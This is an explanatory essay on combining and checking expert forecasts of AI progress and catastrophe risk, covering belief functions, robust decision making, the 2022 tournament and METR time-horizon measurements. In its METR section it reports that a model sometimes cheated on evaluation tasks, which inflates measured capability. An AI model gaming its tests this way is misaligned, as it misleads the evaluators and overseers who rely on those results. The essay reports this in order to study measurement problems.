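An organiser could ask AI experts what length of software task the best new model will complete six months from now, how much electricity data centres will use this year, or what share of companies will report using AI. Resolved questions from the 2022 tournament would also work for experts who haven't seen the answers. A monthly survey such as LEAP could update each expert's weight as results arrive. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* includes a method for learning such weights over repeated rounds.

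Such questions can only distinguish between experts who answer them differently. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future while disagreeing about extinction. If the sceptics and the concerned group gave similar forecasts for next year, they would get similar weights, and the official's estimate would return to near 12.6%.

It is also unclear whether skill at short-term questions carries over to forecasts decades ahead. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' record is on shorter-run questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in one large comparison was open for 214 days. They cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on at least some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than they were over two years or less. A forecast for 2100 covers a period about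 three times as long as that study's 25 years.

An expert whose forecast ranges for next year are too narrow has probably not learned to allow for surprises, and there is little reason to expect her to do better for 2100. Test questions may therefore help identify overconfident experts on both sides. They are much less useful for judging whether a theoretical argument about superintelligent AI is sound, since an expert can predict electricity use very well without having thought about the argument.

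The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* raises but does not answer the question of how far people should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about 2030. Even if the official gave that group 80% of the weight, the linear pool would be 20% if the concerned group were right about 2030 and 5.1% if the sceptics were.

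## Belief functions, ranges and planning without probabilities

The finance ministry official could put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 anywhere from 0.3% to 20%, depending on whom she trusts and how she combines their answers. If she settles on 12.6%, the decimal place makes the figure look measured, although she has read nothing that would justify choosing it over 11% or 14%. Critics call this false precision. Some want governments to ignore such figures, while others would replace the single number with two numbers or a range.

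### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. She can point to similar cases in the past, reason from a reliable theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

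Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

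They acknowledge that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and one of their examples suggests a reply. They ask whether readers would take seriously an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Most people would call that far too high, although the only record is that aliens have never landed, just as AI has never caused an extinction. People can therefore reject some probabilities without a good reference class. But this kind of judgement is too rough to help anyone choose between 1% and 0.01% for AI.

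Scientists can use a reliable theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. They have no comparable theory or data for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI will need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption weak, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

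A defender of forecasting can answer that partial theories are still useful. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, and predictions of specific dates or economic effects as weak. However, a vague estimate at one step of a forecast makes the overall estimate vague too. If a forecaster has good grounds for a 90% chance that AI will surpass people, but can only put the chance of disaster after that between 1% and 50%, her overall estimate for that path to disaster ranges from 0.9% to 45%.

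That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

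The best reply is that giving numbers at least makes such disagreements visible. If two experts both call the risk "serious", one might mean 0.25% and the other 12%, and nobody would notice. Officials who aren't given probabilities will also make their own estimates, as Schneider warned about emissions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is stronger. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and an expert's hunch is a poor one. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is why they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

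Their argument applies mainly to extinction. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they see a role for forecasts of AI's test results and economic effects. The argument therefore applies much less to the economists' probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 than to a figure for extinction by 2100.

### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask them how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose you are about to roll a six-sided die and have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

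You know that one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so its plausibility is 4/6. To get a single probability, you have to make an assumption about the hidden sides. If they resemble the sides you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3. If each is as likely to have a star as to be blank, it is 2.5/6, or 42%.

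Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the mathematics of these belief functions in the 1960s and 1970s. For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is how certain the expert is of a catastrophe, N is how certain she is that there won't be one, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. The die has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

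Lohn calculates a probability from the triplet as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would therefore both say 25%. But the plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% for the first, who thinks she knows everything relevant, and 99.7% for the second, who thinks she knows almost nothing.

This could change how we read the dispute between the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Lohn notes that their triplets might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much there is against one. We don't know whether they meant this, because nobody asked them.

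An analyst can also discount an expert she doesn't fully trust. If she considers an expert 30% reliable, she multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, so [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Lohn suggests that judging a witness's reliability may be easier than judging the truth of the testimony. That is reasonable in a courtroom, but an analyst has little basis for rating an AI expert 30% reliable instead of 60%.

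### Dempster's rule

Suppose expert A has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, which gives the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Expert B has evidence only against it, which gives [0, 0.6, 0.4]. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's.

| | B: against (0.6) | B: ignorance (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A: for (0.2) | Conflict, 0.12 | For, 0.08 |
| A: ignorance (0.8) | Against, 0.48 | Ignorance, 0.32 |

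When one expert's evidence is uninformative, the other's determines the result. The 0.12 stands for a contradiction, since a catastrophe can't both happen and not happen. The rule discards it and divides the other three numbers by 1 − 0.12, or 0.88, so that they add up to 1. The combined triplet is about [0.09, 0.55, 0.36], so belief in a catastrophe is about 9% and its plausibility is about 45%.

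The result depends heavily on what the experts' numbers mean. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and interprets the remaining 85% and 80% in different ways.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 4% | 4% |
| The same certainty, from experts who are 30% reliable | 8% | 58% |

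An official who hears only "15%" and "20%" can't tell which row applies, which is a good argument for Lohn's extra questions.

Dempster's rule also assumes that the experts' evidence is independent. Nic Wilson's *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* shows that two fairly simple assumptions lead to the rule, but notes a common complaint that it is hard to know when evidence is independent, or even what that means. AI experts often read the same papers, so their evidence may not be independent. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling. In the last row of the table, this would lower the combined belief from 8% to 5%, which is between the two experts' individual figures.

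### Two doctors who disagree

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh doubted that discarding the conflict was legitimate, and discussed the problem in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, works through his best-known case. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The only diagnosis they share is the tumour, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. The rule discards it by dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors considered very unlikely becomes certain.

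If one expert assigns 99% to slow AI progress and 1% to moderate progress, and another assigns 99% to rapid progress and 1% to moderate progress, combining their judgments with Dempster's rule makes moderate progress certain.

Zadeh and Ralescu, in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, proposed combining two sources only if a single set of cases could have produced both without contradiction. This rule is so strict that it would forbid combining an expert who gives two outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 with one who gives them 1/3 and 2/3. John Yen, in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied with a different model of the evidence, in which the restriction does not apply.

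Others, such as Rolf Haenni in 2005, blame the doctors' numbers. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both zeros are correct, only the tumour is left, and multiplying the probabilities in the ordinary way gives the same answer. A little doubt about the doctors removes the paradox. If we consider each doctor 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour about 1%, with 5% left as ignorance.

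*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects this defence, because discounting doesn't repair the rule when conflict remains high, and an analyst has no theory for judging beforehand whether she can trust the result. The objection has some force, because we chose 90% after seeing that full trust led to an absurd answer, and in a less obvious case we might not have noticed the problem.

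Another option is to change the rule. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance, while Dubois and Prade's treats it as support for "one or the other". *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares them on a milder example, with 90% and 10% in place of 99% and 1%. Yager's rule assigns 99% to ignorance, while Dubois and Prade's assigns 81% to the two favoured diagnoses jointly, which seems closest to what a sensible patient would conclude.

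Philippe Smets took strong conflict as a sign that the true answer might not be on the list. He therefore left the conflict in the result instead of dividing it out, as *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains. Wilson thinks it is simpler to add "none of these" to the list, which for AI scenarios is the remainder category. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023) extends belief functions to express the fear of events that nobody has thought of, such as the 2008 financial crisis before it happened.

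For experts A and B, the choice of rule matters little. Yager's rule gives [0.08, 0.48, 0.44] and Dempster's gives [0.09, 0.55, 0.36]. If the official thinks a safeguard is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 5%, belief alone exceeds that threshold under both rules.

She gets much less help from a triplet such as [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where belief is far below 5% and plausibility is far above it. If she acts on plausibility, she will pay to prevent almost anything that nobody can rule out, and if she acts on belief, she will ignore every danger that hasn't yet left evidence. She can't assume that the true probability lies between the two, either. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when experts conflict. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of belief functions, tended to agree with Shafer that the set of probabilities between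 those bounds is only a mathematical construct. Lohn's main aim is to communicate risk better, and belief functions are more useful for that than for choosing a policy.

### Ranges that widen with the stakes

Someone can hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. If she thinks any probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20% is reasonable, she has what philosophers call an imprecise credence. A common way to make decisions with an imprecise credence is the maxmin rule. She calculates each option's expected result under the probability in her set that is least favourable to that option, then chooses the option with the best of these results.

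Her decisions then depend on how wide the set is. If it is very wide, she will refuse almost any risk, while a narrow set brings back false precision. Bradley's *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* lists the size of the set among the things an insurer has to settle before making a reasonable decision.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, propose letting the stakes determine the width of the range. They build on Brian Hill's confidence approach. A decision-maker starts with a set of ranges, one inside another, and rates her confidence in each. She can't be more confident in a narrow range than in a wider one that contains it. She then rates the importance of the decision from 0 to 1 and decides how much confidence a decision of that importance requires. Finally, she takes the narrowest range that meets this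 requirement and applies a rule such as maxmin.

Roussos and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that will pay $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The insurer must hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs $5,000 a year, and its price must cover both this cost and the expected payout. Ten invented models give probabilities of a strike from 0.61% to 0.92%.

| Basis for the price | Probability used | Minimum price |
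|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence, 0.68–0.76% | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence, 0.61–0.91% | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Twice the average | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The insurer rates the stakes at 0.75, which calls for medium confidence, and charges at least $5,760. The last row reflects what some underwriters told the researchers they do when they distrust an average. Doubling the average would also protect them, but the factor of two is arbitrary and the higher price could lose customers. The average alone doesn't show how far the models disagree, since ten models that all gave 0.72% would lead to the same price.

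The finance ministry official could use the method for AI. Suppose she has low confidence that the probability of rapid progress is 14%, which is the economists' average, and medium confidence that it is between 7% and 20%, the range covering the middle half of their answers. She has high confidence only in a range from 2% to 40%. A safeguard costs £12 for every £50 of damage it would prevent if progress is rapid, so it pays for itself if the probability is above 24%.

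For a local pilot scheme costing £12 million, low confidence is enough, so she uses 14% and doesn't buy it. For a national scheme costing £12 billion, she requires high confidence and has to consider 40%. At 40%, the expected damage without the scheme would be £20 billion, so she buys it. Her evidence and the ratio of cost to damage are the same in both cases. People who insure their house but not their phone make a similar distinction.

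IPCC findings would suit this method because they can pair a probability range, such as 66 to 100%, with a confidence level. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, examines how such ratings could inform decisions. AI forecasts rarely come with a confidence rating, so the official has to supply her own, and her 40% is as subjective as any single probability.

The method is least helpful for extinction. Roussos and colleagues say that when nobody can identify a best model or defend an average, a decision-maker has to use the full range of results. Under maxmin, the most worried expert's estimate would then determine the policy.

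### Starting from the policies

Lempert and colleagues advised climate planners to start with the available policies instead of the probabilities, an approach they call robust decision making. A planner tests each policy in many possible futures, usually with a computer model, to find where it fails. She then tries to improve it, and considers probabilities only at the end.

Suppose the official is deciding whether to expand retraining and unemployment insurance now or wait until AI causes unemployment. The table gives invented costs in billions of pounds, including the damage done by unemployment.

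| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Expand now | 4 | 10 | 24 |

Expanding now costs £4 billion more if progress is slow and saves £36 billion if it is rapid, so it is the better choice whenever rapid progress is more than one ninth as likely as slow progress. If moderate progress has a probability of 47%, the economists' average estimate, expanding now is better when the probability of rapid progress is above 5.3%.

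Economists, superforecasters and the public all gave rapid progress a much higher probability on average. An official who accepts the costs and the 47% should expand now even if she gives rapid progress only 7%, the 25th percentile of the economists' forecasts, so she doesn't need to know whose forecast is right.

She might also find a better policy, such as passing the necessary laws now but hiring staff only when unemployment starts to rise. Suppose this staged policy would cost £1 billion, £10 billion and £30 billion in the three scenarios. It would then be better than both other policies if rapid progress has a probability between 1.7% and 17.7%. Someone who puts the probability at 20% would still prefer to expand now, but would expect the staged policy to cost only about £0.2 billion more, so disagreement about the probability would matter very little.

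The method works less well when the possible damage is enormous. If every cost under rapid progress were a hundred times higher, the choice between waiting and expanding would flip at a probability of about 0.06%, and few people can say whether the probability is above or below that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss decides the choice however small its probability.

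The table also depends on which futures the official includes. In a world where AI does every job, retraining might waste money. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI strategy, describes one study that combined 14 features of AI's future, such as who develops it and how fast, into more than 15 million scenarios. Testing a policy in all of them would require a computer model, and no model of AI's effects on society is reliable enough. Convergence Analysis also notes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners still have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

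### RAND's advice

Similarly, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to choose the best policy for one predicted date. They say planners should concentrate on plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which the country is unprepared.

Some investments make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts, testing AI systems and tracking their abilities. Other policies depend on the date. A government that adopts strict safety rules for the near future is assuming that AI will advance quickly, while one that waits to see what happens to jobs is assuming that it won't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumption and what would cause them to reconsider it. Their examples include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and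 AI that does more than half of AI research. They don't want these developments to trigger automatic responses, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones and what each one means for policy is hard to specify in advance.

The right time to act also varies with the policy. Security measures should start when tests show that an AI system has a dangerous ability, before anyone sells the system. Help for workers can start after jobs are actually lost, but the government has to build the capacity to provide it years earlier. Sarma and colleagues don't accept that preparing too early always does less harm than preparing too late. Premature rules can hurt small companies and discourage useful research, and people can justify almost any spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

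This advice avoids arguments over whether rapid progress has a probability of 13% or 14%, but it doesn't remove probability from planning. Calling a scenario plausible is a rough judgement of its probability, and a ministry with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each scenario. The official can at least use the threshold in a table like hers to see how accurate that judgement needs to be.

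Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to estimate how the future would change under different policies. A single probability of catastrophe usually reflects some expected response, and readers can't tell how much. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects a space agency to deflect it, the probability of disaster is close to zero, even though the mission is still needed.

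## Checking AI scenario probabilities against events

Nobody can check a forecast of disaster once people have acted to prevent the disaster, and even a forecast that nobody acts on is hard to check. For example, the average economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% probability, which is compatible with either outcome.

### One question, one outcome

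Suppose a forecaster has said 80% on n independent occasions, and 80% was exactly right each time. The share of those events that happen will still vary by chance, with a standard error (the typical distance from the true share) of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

If a forecaster gives 80% to each of a set of independent events and is right to do so, the share that happen has a standard error of 8 percentage points for 25 forecasts and 4 for 100. If the events really happen 70% of the time, 25 forecasts will often fail to reveal her 10-point error, because it is barely larger than the standard error. With 100 forecasts, her error is two and a half times the standard error and will usually show. A survey that asked one scenario question every five years would need 125 years to collect even 25 outcomes.

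Asking more people doesn't make the probabilities easier to check, because the 69 economists were all forecasting the same event. Its outcome will also do little to show whose probability was better. The median economist in that survey gave rapid progress a 10% chance, while the median economist on the LEAP panel gave it 20%. Rapid progress would favour the panel's figure by a factor of two. Any other outcome would favour the survey's figure by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which is hardly any evidence.

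Forecasts of disaster are even harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 independent disasters a 1% chance each. If that is correct, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is 0.1% each, there is a 90% chance that none happens, so we can't confidently tell the two apart from a record with no disasters. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored, because nobody would be alive to do it.

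### Scoring nearer questions

Forecasting organisations score forecasts on many questions that resolve sooner than the scenarios do and have some bearing on them. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 39% probability to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. She thinks the chance that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2027 is 20% if progress is slow, 60% if it is moderate and 90% if it is rapid. Her overall forecast is 0.39 × 0.2 + 0.47 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.9, or about 49%. If AI reaches that level by then, she should raise her probability of rapid progress to 26%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 3%.

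But the score tests only the 49%. A second forecaster might give slow progress 39%, moderate 33% and rapid 28%. He might agree with the first about the chance of eight-hour tasks if progress is slow or moderate, but put it at 75% if progress is rapid. He would also arrive at 49%, so the two would get the same score, although he thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as the first does.

Like using test questions to weight experts, this approach assumes that short-term skill carries over to distant forecasts. It also works best if the questions are independent. If the outcomes of n questions have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

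| Number of forecasts at 80% | Standard error if independent | Standard error if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 18 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 18 points |

Even with this modest correlation, 400 questions are hardly better than 25. AI questions are probably correlated, since one better training method can raise scores on many tests at once. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says some experts see forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI between 2022 and 2026 as one large error. If they are right, the long list of misses is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it looks.

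### How the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts fared

The largest early test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Some of the tournament's AI questions had resolved by the summer of 2025. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to AI doing at least as well as it did, according to the institute's review of the tournament's accuracy.

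| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If a forecaster is calibrated, the probability she gave to a result at least as high as the actual one is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. The superforecasters' figures for the three tests were all 20.1% or lower. A calibrated group would have a 0.8% chance (0.201³) of figures this low if the tests were independent, and about a 20% chance if the scores always rose and fell together. The actual chance is somewhere in between, so the results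 suggest a bias but don't prove one.

The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The finance ministry official therefore can't use this record to choose between the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%.

The questions about more advanced AI are still open, and some will be hard to settle. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence, will affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and about 21% by 2050. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and superforecasters gave that only a 13% chance by 2070. The probability is lower for the later date mainly because the second definition is stricter, though different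 numbers of people answered the two questions.

For another question, superforecasters and experts estimated when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, do well on questions from many fields and on interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The question would remain unresolved if an AI met every requirement except learning the game, even if that AI had already transformed the economy.

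### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real events with the speed of events in the scenario. A pace of 75% means three months of progress in the scenario take four months in reality. For 2025, the team estimated a pace of about 65% on quantitative predictions and judged most of the others to be on schedule. By mid-2026, its estimate was roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and the method of combining them.

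That increase may be partly because the second grading left out the test-score predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The team also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research when the storyline began. This revision alone made progress on that measure look slower.

The predictions without numbers had mixed results. The team thinks its chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China combines its AI projects and gives them priority for computing power, which the team believes has not happened. The team's biggest numerical miss was its forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and it now wonders whether it chose the wrong survey. It may have, but forecasters who can reconsider a measure after missing can easily grade themselves too generously.

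People using other measures disagree about whether progress is ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that reality is far behind, based on data from inside OpenAI. There, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. Both could be right, since AI can improve quickly on well-defined problems while still struggling with the messy work of a research department, and a single figure for the scenario's pace hides this difference.

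The team has also revised its dates in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about three years later, and Lifland moved his about four years later. According to the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), the December 2025 version of their computer model gave May 2031 as a typical date for an AI that codes almost without human help and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the later dates to the model's fuller treatment of shortages of power, data centres and chips. In 2026, both forecasters moved their dates earlier.

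Such reversals are not a sign of bad forecasting. A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of her own revisions. A long series of changes in one direction would be more suspicious.

The size of a forecaster's revisions is also evidence about her calibration. If p is her probability for an event, p(1 − p) measures her uncertainty. If she is calibrated, the squared changes in p should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p). Suppose she moves from 50% to 30% and then to 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, but p(1 − p) has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. A gap like this across many questions would suggest that she overreacts to news. One series proves little, but researchers can apply the test without waiting for AGI.

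The team's record is harder to interpret because the team changed what it is forecasting. Its members had not agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down, and in mid-2026 they decided that their dates would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If a treaty delays AI by ten years, nobody will be able to tell whether those dates were right.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that extrapolating from programmers' productivity, AI companies' revenue and METR's task lengths gave him nearly the same date for automated coding. But he chose the inputs for all three extrapolations. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, and acknowledges that its existing views may still have influenced the choices.

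### A Millennium Prize Problem in 2026

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, or to help substantially in solving one. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

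In November 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of the remaining six, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so this question resolved more clearly than most questions about AI do. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*.

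On the yes/no version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the median expert's 60% scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Experts who gave probabilities above 81% score less than 0.04, and those who gave probabilities below 30% score more than 0.49. The median expert correctly considered the event more likely than not, and the surprise was that it happened 14 years before the deadline.

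How surprising the date was depends on how the experts spread their 60% over the years. A constant chance of about 6% a year from 2026 to 2040 gives about a 60% chance over the whole period. Someone who expected AI to keep improving would put less on the first year and more on later ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave a 5% chance that AI would solve such a problem that year.

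Someone who assigns a 5% probability to each of 40 independent events should expect two of them to happen, and has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Judging forecasters by their most famous miss is misleading, because people will remember the event that happened and forget most of the other forecasts.

Still, the proof should change the official's opinion of these forecasters. Suppose she had given an 80% chance that their 5% was right and a 20% chance that they were too cautious and the true figure was 25%. After the proof, the probability that they were too cautious rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 56%. If she also knows about the Olympiad and the test scores from 2022, she has reason to raise it further, although the same mistake may be behind all of them.

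She learns less from the proof about which scenario will best match 2030. The much faster research in the rapid scenario now looks more likely, but it also covers novels and household robots. A forecaster could have been far too pessimistic about mathematics and still be right about robots.

### Task length at the end of 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

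On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already most of the way to the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left.

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours was reasonable given the older trend. If task length doubles every seven months, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 6.4 hours. But starting from the May result, even a seven-month doubling time gives about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, so the experts' median will probably turn out too low.

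The median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030 among the same experts, 2028 among the superforecasters and 2037 among the public. These dates will be a better test if METR can still measure tasks of that length.

Measuring AI time horizons has become difficult. METR times skilled people on each task, has an AI attempt it several times, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. To find the point where success falls to 80% or 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and the best systems now fail few of them. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that even the 12-hour figure for February 2026, at 50% success, has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

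Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated on its tasks. The table shows the result for 50% success under different ways of handling those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Task length at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
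| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A forecaster who had predicted 12 hours would look accurate on the first row and far off on the third. The figures can't settle LEAP's question, which is about 80% success, but they show why question writers need to specify how to treat cheating before anyone answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

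*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from the years when AI was improving within the easier range could overestimate progress in the years that follow.

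### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems' forecasts of events that have not yet happened when the systems answer. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

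"Indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is more likely when samples are small. The superforecasters' score on questions from prediction markets, where one-off events matter most, is based on only 57 resolved questions. Their forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of past forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

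Live tournaments avoid this problem. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September an AI won it, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the developer of the winning AI had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

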